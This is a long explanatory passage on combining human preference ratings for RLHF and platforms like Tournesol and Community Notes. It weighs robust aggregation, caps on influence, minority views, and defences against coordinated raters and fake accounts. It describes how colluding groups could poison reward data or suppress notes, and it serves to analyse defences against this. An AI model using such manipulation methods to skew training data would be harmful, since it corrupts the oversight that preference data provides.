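Random dictatorship doesn't require a separate model for each rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model with the right weights, choosing its answers at random, can give every rater the same average reward, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

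Ordinary pooled RLHF nearly has this property. If deployment queries resemble the training comparisons and every rater always chooses the answer they prefer, each rater gets the same average reward from the fitted model as from a vote on each query, and can't gain by lying. But if honest choices are as noisy as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, raters can gain by choosing more consistently than they honestly would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating further always helps a little more, so no misreport is optimal.

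Whether a perfectly consistent rater can gain by misreporting depends on how the developer uses the scores. In the Borda example, the answer with the highest score won, so a false vote between A and C could decide whether A beat B, and the rater gained by ranking A last. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead assume a model that answers each two-way query at random according to the fitted probabilities. Further training that pushes a chatbot towards the highest-scoring answers would bring back the incentive to misreport.

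The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when at least three options can win, so it doesn't rule out voting on each query, which has only two. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof without a dictator. The overall outcome combines many such votes, but a rater's rewards add up across queries, so a lie on one query can't bring a gain on another. Pessimistic Median of MLEs similarly avoids the theorem by holding a separate vote on each feature.

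Avoiding the theorem doesn't guarantee high total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare, where welfare is measured as the improvement over coin flips. The worst case is a small group with a very strong preference facing a large majority that weakly prefers the opposite.

This pattern didn't arise in people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems or chatbot responses, the last of which came from 2,387 annotators. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. These calculations used preferences fitted to existing choices, so they measure the lost welfare but don't test whether real raters would become more honest.

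### Paying raters to be honest

Developers could also use money to discourage lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers several such schemes for human feedback. One family, named VCG after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, charges each rater for the loss their report causes others. In the example with options a and b, rater 1's lie reduces rater 2's reward by 1/2. Rater 1 would have to pay 1/2 to gain 1/4, and so would do better to be honest.

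Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers. A related method, Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. Both seem better suited to careless raters than to raters who want to influence the system. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them often impractical. A VCG charge, for instance, requires the developer to express rewards in money and to collect payment from raters, who normally expect to be paid.

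## What caps do to minority views

Suppose 60 raters like an item and give it +1, while the other 40 dislike it twice as strongly and give it −2. The item's score then depends heavily on the rule for combining the ratings.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | −0.2 |
| Robustified mean, L = 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% at each end | 0 |
| Median, or regularized median with L = 0.1 | +1 |
| 20% quantile, or Tournesol's regularized version with L = 0.1 | −2 |

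The median would still be +1 if the 40 raters had entered −200, while the mean turns negative once their dislike is more than 1.5 times as strong as the others' liking. If the same 40 people disagree with the same 60 on a thousand items, the median reflects the view of the 60 on all of them.

Plain comparisons also hide some of this strength of feeling. Suppose each rater compares the item with a neutral one worth 0. If raters always choose the one they prefer, 60% choose the item and the fitted gap is +0.41. If they choose as noisily as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, only 48.6% choose the item and the gap is −0.05, because raters with a weak preference choose against that preference more often. The noise in raters' choices therefore carries some information about how much they care, which is lost under a rule that counts only each rater's usual choice.

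The 20% quantile instead gives objectors so much weight that about a fifth of raters can block an item. With 100 raters who give either +1 or −2, Tournesol's regularized version scores the item +1 if 12 of them object, 0 if 20 do and −2 if 36 do. Letting a fifth of raters block an item seems reasonable for a site that recommends videos, since it has plenty of others to recommend. It would be a poor rule for a chatbot's answer about evolution if a fifth of raters disliked the answer on religious grounds. An organized group could also block items deliberately.

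### When a cap helps a minority

A cap can also protect a minority. Suppose ten of a project's thousand raters grew up speaking a regional language. Each of the ten compares five pairs of answers in that language and always picks the one that uses the formal form of address. A contractor who learned the language at school compares 200 pairs and always picks the informal one.

If the developer pools the labels, the informal answers win 200 to 50, a gap of 1.39 in their favour. With a cap of five labels per rater, the formal answers win 50 to 5, a gap of 2.30 in favour of the formal answers. A cap on scores has a similar effect. If the ten speakers each give an answer +1 and the contractor gives it −100, the mean is −8.2, but the regularized median with L = 0.1 is +0.9.

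The regularized median is less helpful to very small communities, a side effect that a ceiling on labels doesn't have. With four native speakers instead of ten, the pull towards zero would leave a score of only +0.3. In Mehestan's last step, even ten speakers who all agreed could raise an answer to only 0.14.

### Why dissent can look like an attack

It would help if a developer could discount malicious raters and still count sincere ones who disagree with the majority, but the ratings alone aren't always enough to do this.

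Suppose 90% of raters report +1 and 10% report −1. If everyone is sincere, the average honest opinion is 0.8. If the 10% are malicious, it is 1.0. The reports are identical in both cases, so any rule must return the same score z in both. Since 0.8 and 1.0 are 0.2 apart,

|z − 0.8| + |z − 1.0| ≥ 0.2,

and at least one of the two errors is 0.1 or more. A rule that uses chance does no better on average, and collecting more ratings doesn't help if the proportions stay the same.

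The median returns 1.0, which is right if the dissenters are malicious and off by 0.2 if they are sincere. The safest choice is z = 0.9, which counts the dissenters at half their share and is off by 0.1 in either case. In general, if a share δ of raters differ from the rest by D, every rule has a worst-case error of at least δD/2.

Suppose ten raters report −1, eighty report 0 and ten report +1. The honest average is 10/90, or 0.11, if the ten at −1 are malicious, and −0.11 if the ten at +1 are. The reports are the same in both cases, so any rule is off by at least 0.11 in one of them, even though no two honest raters differ by more than 1 in either. This matches the lower bound that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved for learning with malicious users.

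Researchers who study training across many computers have found the same obstacle. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that a server can confuse a malicious participant's gradient with that of an honest participant who has unusual data. According to *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), no meaningful guarantee is possible without a limit on how much the honest participants differ. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that if a share δ of participants is malicious and honest ones typically differ by ρ, the best possible guarantee on the error is of order √δ · ρ. This error doubles if honest participants differ twice as much, and it is zero only if nobody is malicious or all honest participants agree.

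### How much robust rules lose without any attack

Karimireddy and colleagues also measured what happens to unusual but honest participants. They trained models to recognise handwritten digits on a dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others. None of the 20 participants was malicious. In one version they each had a similar mix of digits, and in another their data differed.

They then tried an attack on a balanced dataset with 25 participants. Five malicious participants copied everything one honest participant sent. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original, and together they make one person's data count six times. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

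| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, differing data | Copying attack, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

When the data differed, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned the two or three most common digits and little about the rest, even without an attack. Under the copying attack, they did worse than models trained with the plain mean.

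Centred clipping did much better. It starts from a guess at the average, moves any gradient farther than τ from the guess to distance τ, and then averages. With a guess of 0 and τ = 1, the 60–40 example scores +0.2. With τ = 2 it scores −0.2, the same as the mean. So a developer can limit each rater's influence without letting the majority decide everything, though a tight limit still hides how strongly the minority feels.

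Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is bucketing, which puts participants into random buckets, averages within each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. In the 60–40 example, a typical bucket of five contains two objectors and averages −0.2, so the median of the twenty averages will usually be −0.2. But one malicious rater can distort a whole bucket's average. Eleven malicious raters in different buckets would control the median, whereas without buckets it would take about half of all raters.

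### The same problem in preference training

Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the problem for preference training. They write that a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions may produce the same gradients as an attacker who spreads medical misinformation, and that no existing method handles this.

They suggest that a developer could recruit a small set of trusted participants and reject updates that differ too much from theirs, or check whether a participant's preferences on safe prompts match known safe behaviour. Either defence would make attacks harder, but neither distinguishes a sincere dissenter from someone imitating one. The choice of trusted participants also determines which opinions count as normal.

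They propose a formal threshold as future work. The developer would assume that each honest participant's preferences lie within a fixed distance of a shared starting point, and treat anyone farther away as adversarial. In the 90–10 example, with +1 as the starting point, a limit of 1.5 excludes every dissenter and a limit of 2.5 excludes none. The developer can't tell from the ratings which limit is right, and so has to decide how much disagreement to allow or use other information, such as who the raters are.

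### Filters that remove a point of view

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a rater's poor quality can be hard to separate from their opinions, so a developer who tries to remove raters only for poor quality may also remove some for their opinions.

The study used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For each rater, it compared how much the ratings varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of prompts that the person had rated. A rater counted as inconsistent if ratings within a theme varied almost as much as, or more than, those in the random sets.

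The more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. A developer who drops inconsistent raters would therefore also drop the more permissive ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how this affects small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the prompt's harm rating was above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results list 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did, so the 18.6% may combine both. Some flips may be due to chance, since a panel of five can easily go either way on a prompt that divides people.

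It isn't clear that the consistent raters were better. A rater who gives 90 to a request for a recipe and 10 to a question about safe doses looks less consistent than one who gives every drug-related prompt 90, but may have read more carefully. But some variation clearly isn't a minority view. In the PRISM data, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

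Most disagreement between raters probably isn't error. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements seemed to be pure mistakes. Xu and colleagues want dataset publishers to release each rater's labels instead of one combined label. Individual labels would also let a developer check how a cap affects minority views.

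Some methods reduce the influence of both mistakes and unusual tastes. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for image generators, called Adaptive-DPO. It gives a label less weight if the model being trained assigns it a low probability and the model's predictions about it keep changing during training. The researchers intend the method to suppress both errors and what they call "valid but niche preferences". In one of their examples, 18 of 25 people preferred the left image and 7 the right, while the dataset's label favoured the right. Suppressing that label would treat the preference of those 7 people as noise.

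The evidence that minority labels do damage comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random. Flipping 20% of them lowered an automatic quality score from 0.16 to 0.00. But random flips behave like mistakes, not like the labels of people who share a taste, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels are distributed differently. The experiment shows that errors hurt training, but it doesn't measure what people with unusual tastes lose when the method discounts their labels.

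### What raters are for

Whether a developer should discount outliers depends on why the developer is asking people for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have.

In the first, extension, raters stand in for the developer, who doesn't have time to judge every case. In the second, evidence, raters tell the developer something new about facts or about what a community thinks. In the third, authority, raters help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. The table uses Coyne's examples and applies the distinction to outliers.

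| Role | Example | Should outliers count for less? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Yes, if they misjudge what the developer wants |
| Evidence about facts | Is this advice on medication dosage correct? | Often, because a lone answer is more likely to be a mistake |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | No, because the developer is trying to measure the range of opinion |
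| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | No, because raters count as representatives, whether or not they agree |

Coyne uses the InstructGPT paper as an example of extension, in which raters stand in for the researchers. The paper says that the researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense for extension, but it would defeat the purpose if the raters were supposed to represent the public. Coyne argues that trained systems neglect minorities partly because developers use tools suited to extension, such as removing outliers, on questions where raters should be representatives or evidence of public opinion.

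A ceiling on labels per rater is easier to defend than a median in the last two roles. The ceiling limits how often each person votes, regardless of how they vote, and a body of representatives normally gives its members equal votes. The median also gives equal votes, but lets the majority win outright. Coyne notes that majority rule is a common way to settle disputes, and is easier to accept when people who lose one vote can win others. Under a median, a group of 40 that faces the same 60 on every item would lose every time.

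For factual questions, a cap on each rater's influence may be a mistake. If one pharmacist and twenty laypeople judge advice about doses, the developer may want the pharmacist to have most of the influence. Outliers can also matter because the people an answer would harm may be the only ones who notice the danger. Coyne warns against recruiting a diverse group to catch such dangers and then averaging away what its members report.

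Coyne recommends a separate training process for each kind of question. The developer must then decide which role applies and how to combine the results, and people may disagree about both. A harm rating, for example, could be a factual judgment about injuries, a report of community standards or a vote on policy.

### Caps within groups

If a developer knows each rater's group, one remedy is to apply a robust rule within each group and then average the results, weighted by group size. In the 60–40 example, if the 40 objectors form one group, the group medians are +1 and −2 and the combined score is −0.2, the same as the mean. If one objector entered −1,000 instead of −2, the combined score wouldn't change. If each group's score is a regularized median with limit L and the group has weight w, removing one rater moves the combined score by at most wL.

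This only works if raters who disagree are mostly in different groups. If the developer groups raters by country, and two countries each have the same 60–40 split, both medians are +1 and the objectors are no better off than before. Small groups are also easier to take over, since three raters can control the median of five.

Averaging group medians also brings back an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose three raters in the minority group want −1, −2 and −3, and the majority group's median is +1. With weights of 0.6 for the majority and 0.4 for the minority, honest reports give a combined score of −0.2. If the rater who wants −2 reports −3, the minority's median becomes −3 and the combined score drops to −0.6, which is closer to what that rater wants.

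### Max-min and limits on harm

Max-min objectives, such as the one in MaxMin-RLHF, favor the outcome that is best for the worst-off rater. In the 60–40 example, if the alternative is a neutral item worth 0, max-min rejects the original item because the objectors would get −2. It would also reject an item that 99 raters gave +1 and a single rater gave −0.01. Max-min therefore lets any one rater veto an item, which is nearly the opposite of capping each rater's influence.

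Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a more flexible approach, harm-bounded alignment. The developer sets a minimum welfare level for each rater, then maximises total welfare among the policies that meet every minimum. Welfare is again the gain over coin flips, so a minimum of zero is always achievable. The method works like a weighted sum of everyone's preferences, with extra weight for raters who would otherwise fall below their minimum. Max-min is the special case where everyone has the same minimum, set as high as a single policy can meet for all of them.

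They also describe a softer rule, "public spirit", under which a person may lose something if others gain enough. Suppose a chatbot receives two kinds of query equally often:

- On the first, 90 raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 point, and ten prefer B by 4 points.
- On the second, the 90 prefer C to D by 1 point, and the ten prefer D by 1 point.

The chatbot always answers C to the second kind of query under each of the following objectives, so only its answers to the first kind change.

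| Objective | How often it answers A | Each of the 90 | Each of the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | 100% | +0.50 | −1.25 | 32.5 |
| Public spirit, equal weight on own and average welfare | 47% | +0.24 | −0.19 | 19.3 |
| Nobody worse off than with coin flips | 37.5% | +0.19 | 0 | 16.9 |
| Max-min | 30% | +0.15 | +0.15 | 15.0 |

The minimum protects the ten by yielding to them on the question they care about most. But it takes away more than 60% of what each person in the majority would have gained, and it would do the same to the other 99 raters if only one rater had these preferences instead of ten.

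Wojtowicz and colleagues saw this pattern in their data on chatbot responses. Maximising total welfare, ordinary pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than coin flips would have. A minimum prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter minimums lowered it more. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people, and everyone else would have gained if those people had been removed from the dataset.

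Raters can exploit this protection. If one of the ten claims to prefer D to C by 3 points instead of 1, the developer has to compensate for a mostly invented loss. The chatbot then answers A only 12.5% of the time, and the liar's real welfare rises from 0 to +0.5. The 90–10 argument applies here too, because a malicious rater can ask for the same protection as a sincere one.

Minimums for groups reduce this problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the method also works with a group's average preferences instead of an individual's. A developer could cap each rater's influence on the group's preferences and then guarantee the group a minimum. One liar among ten would have much less effect, but the developer would again have to decide who belongs to which group. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the minimums gains power over the result, but do not say who that should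 be.

### Separate reward models

If people mainly disagree about the answers they get themselves, a separate reward model for each group can give each side what it wants. Separate models can't resolve disputes over what a system should tell everyone. A small group's model also depends on fewer raters, so each has more influence over it and caps matter more.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trains separate models for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, with data from PRISM. It starts from a general reward model. For each country, it keeps the comparisons where local raters disagreed with that model, then gives less weight to those where the disagreement was large. At the formula's simplest setting, a comparison that contradicts a score gap of 1 gets a weight of 0.37, and one that contradicts a gap of 3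 gets 0.05.

The test measured how often each model predicted the local raters' choices, both on all comparisons and on those that reflected country-specific preferences. The figures are averages over the seven countries for the smaller of the two starting models.

| Training | All comparisons | Country-specific comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's data | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| All data, with large disagreements weighted down | 61.1% | 18.2% |
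| Only comparisons that contradict the general model | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Only those comparisons, with large disagreements weighted down | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| The same, after tuning | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Even a model trained on all of a country's own data got nearly three quarters of that country's distinctive preferences wrong. Giving large disagreements less weight greatly improved overall accuracy when Oh and colleagues trained only on contradictory comparisons, but it lowered accuracy on country-specific comparisons in both tests. They don't consider high accuracy on country-specific comparisons necessarily good, because it may mean that a model has become biased. But their weighting favours views close to the general model's, so a group can have its own reward model and still lose the preferences that most set it apart.

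## How caps hold against coordinated groups

When each rater's influence is capped, a group's maximum influence still grows in proportion to its size. Under a rule with Lipschitz resilience L, F raters who act together can move an item's score by up to F·L, because removing them one at a time changes the score by at most L per rater. With L = 0.1, ten accounts can move a score by up to 1. Privacy guarantees weaken in the same way as a group grows.

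How close a group gets to this limit depends on who else has rated the item. The table shows the regularized median with L = 0.1 when ten accounts all enter 100.

| Honest ratings of the item | Score without the group | Score with the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Three at 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Thirty spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0 | about 0.25 |
| Ten at 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten honest raters who agree exactly can cancel the group's effect, and thirty who disagree can reduce it to a quarter of the limit. But when ratings are sparse, a group that can choose its targets will find plenty of items with almost no honest ratings.

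If one person can open unlimited accounts, the number of fake accounts, F, has no limit, and neither does their combined influence, F·L. Lowering the cap L doesn't solve this, because it limits honest raters too. Holding 1,000 fake accounts to a total movement of 1 would require an L of 0.001, and an item that every honest rater scores 1 would then need 1,000 raters to count in full. An ordinary median doesn't help either, since one person can control it once their fake accounts make up more than half of an item's raters. A cap therefore has to come with a limit on how many votes one person can get.

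### Email domains, vouching and voting rights

Anyone can join Tournesol, so Hoang and colleagues needed a way to limit votes per person without checking identity documents. Solidago starts from email addresses, because some organisations, such as universities, normally give each person only one, while free email services let one person open many. A user with a confirmed address at a trusted domain starts with a trust score of 0.8, and everyone else starts with 0.

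Users can also vouch for people they know. An algorithm called LipschiTrust then spreads trust from user to user:

1. Give each user their starting trust.
2. Multiply each user's trust by β = 0.8 and divide the result among the people they vouch for. A built-in vouch, worth five ordinary ones, goes to nobody.
3. Add what each user receives to their starting trust, and lower any total above 1 to 1.
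4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing.

Someone with a trust score of 0.8 who vouches for one friend gives that friend 0.8 × 0.8/6, or about 0.11. If they vouch for a second friend, each gets 0.09. The first friend loses little because of the built-in vouch, so users have little reason to withhold vouches.

The factor β limits how much trust one person can pass on. Nobody's trust exceeds 1, so a user gives at most β to the people they vouch for. Those people can pass on at most β² of it, the next ones β³, and so on. The total is at most

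β + β² + β³ + … = β/(1 − β),

which is 4 for β = 0.8. A trusted user who opens a thousand fake accounts and vouches for all of them therefore gives them at most four units of trust between them, even if the fake accounts also vouch for each other. With the user's own vote, that makes five units. So the limit per person can be up to five times the limit per account, or 0.5 instead of 0.1.

*The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) describes SumUp, an older system built on a similar idea. It collects votes through a social network and limits how many can travel along each link. If a crowd of fake accounts has only a few links to real people, only a few of its votes get through.

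Trust scores alone would leave newcomers without any vote. Solidago therefore gives all of an item's raters a minimum vote, which can be as high as 1. It sets this minimum as high as it can without letting the extra weight, beyond what trust alone would give, exceed

2 + 0.1 × trusted weight,

where the trusted weight is the sum of the trust scores of everyone who rated the item. Suppose 30 fully trusted people have rated a video. The allowance is 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 units, which the accounts with no trust have to share.

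| Zero-trust accounts rating the video | Vote of each | Combined weight | Most they can move the score in the last step (L = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.5 |

Opening more than five fake accounts gains nothing. If no trusted user has rated the video, the allowance is 2, so fake accounts can raise its score to at most 0.2, just below the score needed for a recommendation.

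Lowering a score is easier, because about a fifth of the raters can pull down Tournesol's 20% quantile. In the example, the zero-trust accounts hold 5 of the 35 units of weight, or 14%. When a video's trusted weight is below about 13, their share can exceed a fifth.

All of this depends on the trusted domains. A person with three university addresses can get three trusted accounts, and whoever runs a trusted domain can create as many as they like.

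The system also disadvantages real people who have no email address at a trusted domain, including many self-employed and retired people. On each video, they share the allowance with all the fake accounts. A sincere person who rates the example video alongside 499 fake accounts gets a hundredth of a vote. To reach a trust score of 0.8 through vouching, that person would need vouches from eight people with scores of 0.8 who vouch for nobody else. If people with university addresses tend to like different videos from everyone else, the video scores will favour the ones that people with university addresses like.

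### Agreement across viewpoints in Community Notes

Another defence is to require support from people who usually disagree, so that a group can't win by numbers alone. X does this in Community Notes, where contributors write notes on misleading posts and other contributors rate them. The core of the algorithm predicts each rating from four terms:

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is rater u's leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness, and f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which mostly follows political orientation. If only people on one side of that scale like a note, the product f_u·f_n accounts for most of its support and i_n stays low. X shows a note to the public only if i_n reaches about 0.40 and the note passes further checks.

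A penalty in the fit also keeps i_n low until enough people have rated the note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that give the note no support. If k ratings exceed what the other three terms predict by r on average, then

i_n = r · k/(k + 9).

With r = 0.8, a note needs nine ratings to reach 0.40, and with r = 0.6 it needs 18. As with the regularized median, one early rating can move the score only a little, but several together can move it a lot.

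In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were really helpful. In a first test, 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. The main datasets were much sparser, with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, which were distributed as they are on X. On these datasets, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished, even though every rater was still honest.

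They then added raters who marked down helpful notes on one side of the viewpoint scale. When these coordinated raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while notes on the other side were unaffected. If honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% coordinated raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

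The algorithm has a filter that removes raters who agree with its final decisions less than two thirds of the time. In a simulation where bad raters marked down all helpful notes without coordinating, the filter caught most of them until they made up about 12% of raters. Beyond that, their ratings changed the final decisions, so they agreed with those decisions often enough to pass the filter. Any filter that scores raters by their agreement with a result they help produce has this weakness.

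A fifth of all raters is a very large group on X, where more than 1.1 million people had rated notes by June 2025. But the simulation spread its bad raters across all the notes, while a group that cares about one note can use all its accounts to rate it. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Gaming Consensus*, using real ratings from January 2025 without affecting the live site. They calculated how many additional ratings would lift each recent note over the threshold if the accounts appeared to hold suitable viewpoints.

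| Notes with a score below | Share that fewer than ten ratings could lift over the threshold |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| 0.24 (lowest half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2–31.6% |

The higher figures assume that the accounts can appear to hold more extreme viewpoints. Because viewpoints are only estimated from past ratings, a coordinated group can look more diverse than it is. Groups of this size could manipulate many notes near the threshold, but not very poor ones. The calculation leaves out X's other safeguards and the ratings a note attracts once the public can see it, both of which would make manipulation harder.

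### The defences X added

Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, also describe the defence X adopted. Anyone can still rate any note, but X also asks a sample of contributors for ratings and calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note as helpful.

Sampling contributors makes it much less useful for a group to concentrate its accounts on one note. If X samples 1% of contributors, a group needs about 1,000 accounts to have ten in the sample. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating a single note without the safeguards costs about $30, nearly all of it for maintaining accounts, and that a 1% sample would make it about a hundred times as expensive. These figures come from a simple cost model, not from attempts to manipulate the live system.

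X also looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, so a group is easier to detect if it uses the same accounts on many notes. X can drop those accounts' ratings or recalculate a note's score without them. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.

Sampling has an advantage over stricter identity checks, which would exclude some honest contributors, and over a higher threshold, which would delay good notes. It also doesn't require X to keep its algorithm or data secret.

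Laprevotte uses ratings from sampled contributors to test a different publication rule. A note qualifies if the evidence in its favour is at least as strong, on eight measures, as it was for several notes that X has published. The rule caps the weight of each rating, and the note must still qualify after one more opposing rating of the maximum weight. Of 857,256 notes from 2025 and 2026, about three quarters of those that X had published qualified, as did 35,945 others. Sampled raters liked these additional notes about as much as the notes that X had published but that did not qualify under the rule.

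The guarantee against one opposing rating could be extended to two or ten, but each increase would delay or exclude more notes. It also protects only against opposition, not against a group that wants to get a note published. The main obstacle to such a group is that the note has to match the earlier ones, with total support worth at least about eight typical ratings.

### Weighting raters by their record

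*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving some raters more weight than others. It multiplies i_n, a note's estimated helpfulness in X's formula, by ρ_u, which measures how strongly a rater's ratings follow that helpfulness after removing the effects of leniency and viewpoint. A rater with no record starts with a ρ_u of 1. For raters who respond only to viewpoint, choose at random or always give the same answer, ρ_u drifts towards 0 and their ratings count for less.

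Weighting raters only by how predictable they are would have been a mistake, because strong partisans are very predictable. Goyal and colleagues found that a standard statistical method for doing this gave strong partisans the most influence.

In a test on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than X's formula to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy was measured against each method's own later estimates, so this test can't show whether those estimates were right. In a simulation with known true scores and 30% bad raters, the average squared error fell from 0.194 to 0.143.

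A test of coordinated suppression used 100 groups formed from real raters with established records. Each group gave the lowest rating to good notes from the opposite side. The table shows how far the targeted notes typically moved, in standard deviations of all notes' scores.

| Raters per group | Equal weights | Weights based on record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
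| 80 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Goyal and colleagues report an improvement of 8–39% in squared distance, but the typical distance fell by only 4–22%. The weights help, but larger groups still do more damage.

The weights don't work as a cap either, because the formula sets no maximum, though 98% of raters in the main dataset had weights between 0.48 and 1.45. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that raters could build up a good record and then misuse it, and that a large group could shift the scores that determine everyone's record.

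They also discuss whether the weights merely reward conformity. They answer that the viewpoint term accounts for political disagreement, and that an expert who spots an error early will gain weight once others agree. This is less reassuring for a chatbot's reward model, because raters disagree about tone, religion, risk and many other things that don't fit on one scale, and that disagreement could lower a sincere rater's weight.

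### What changes when a developer hires the raters

X and Tournesol let anyone join and choose what to rate. A developer who hires raters can check that each account belongs to one person, limit how many labels each person gives and decide who judges what. These controls put a firm limit on F, but hired raters can still coordinate by agreeing on their answers, sharing accounts or using the same language model to choose answers.

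Feedback from a chatbot's users is more like Community Notes, because people choose which responses to rate and may have several accounts. X's sampling defence would suit this case. A developer could ask randomly chosen users to rate particular responses, fit one reward model to their ratings and another to the volunteered ratings, and investigate any responses the two models score differently.

The requirement for agreement across viewpoints is harder to transfer to preference data. Notes on X had about 69 ratings each in the data Selvam and colleagues used, but many preference datasets have one label per comparison, which can't show agreement between people who usually disagree. A developer would have to collect several labels for at least some comparisons, or look for agreement on broader features of the responses.

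Mistakes are also less visible in a reward model. When a bad note is published, readers see it and rate it down, but people may not notice a distorted reward until the chatbot has learned from it.

### Assigning comparisons at random

Random assignment prevents a group from concentrating on its targets. Suppose 1,000 raters label ten comparisons each, and 100 of the 10,000 comparisons concern one topic. Fifty colluding raters have 500 labels between them, enough to label the whole topic if they can choose their comparisons. If the developer assigns comparisons at random, the group will label about five of the 100.

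If three raters judge each comparison and the majority decides, the 50 colluders will have a majority on only about 0.7% of comparisons. With 200 colluders, this rises to about 10%.

Conferences face a similar problem when they assign papers to reviewers. Reviewers say which papers they would like to review, and some have made deals with authors to request each other's papers. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that limits the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. The algorithm finds the probabilities that give the best expected match between reviewers' expertise and papers within this limit, then uses them to draw a random assignment.

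On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference, limiting every assignment probability to 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible match quality. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) estimates that this approach lowers assignment quality by 5–15%. Its analysis of collusion between strangers also suggests that organisers should try to increase the chance of catching colluders. Catching them seems easier with hired raters, because the developer knows who gave each label.

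A limit of 50% still gives a dishonest reviewer an even chance of getting the paper they want. Limits can be much lower for reward data when most raters can judge most comparisons. With 1,000 suitable raters and three per comparison, each rater has a 0.3% chance of getting a particular comparison.

Specialist topics are more vulnerable. If only 20 of the raters are doctors and five of them collude, those five will have a majority on 14% of the medical comparisons. The developer could add raters without medical training, but their labels would be less accurate.

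Random assignment also can't stop a group from pushing the same preference everywhere. Suppose A and B are two styles of answer that come up throughout the dataset, and honest raters prefer A 60% of the time. If 5% of raters always choose B, the fitted reward gap falls from 0.41 to 0.28, and if 20% do, B gets the higher reward.

### Discounting raters who move together

Another option is to give raters less weight when they seem connected. If g raters' errors have a correlation of c with each other, their average is only as precise as that of

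g / (1 + (g − 1)c)

independent raters. Fifty accounts with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent raters, and fifty with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 8.5. A developer who weighted them this way would leave fifty copies of one person with little more than one vote.

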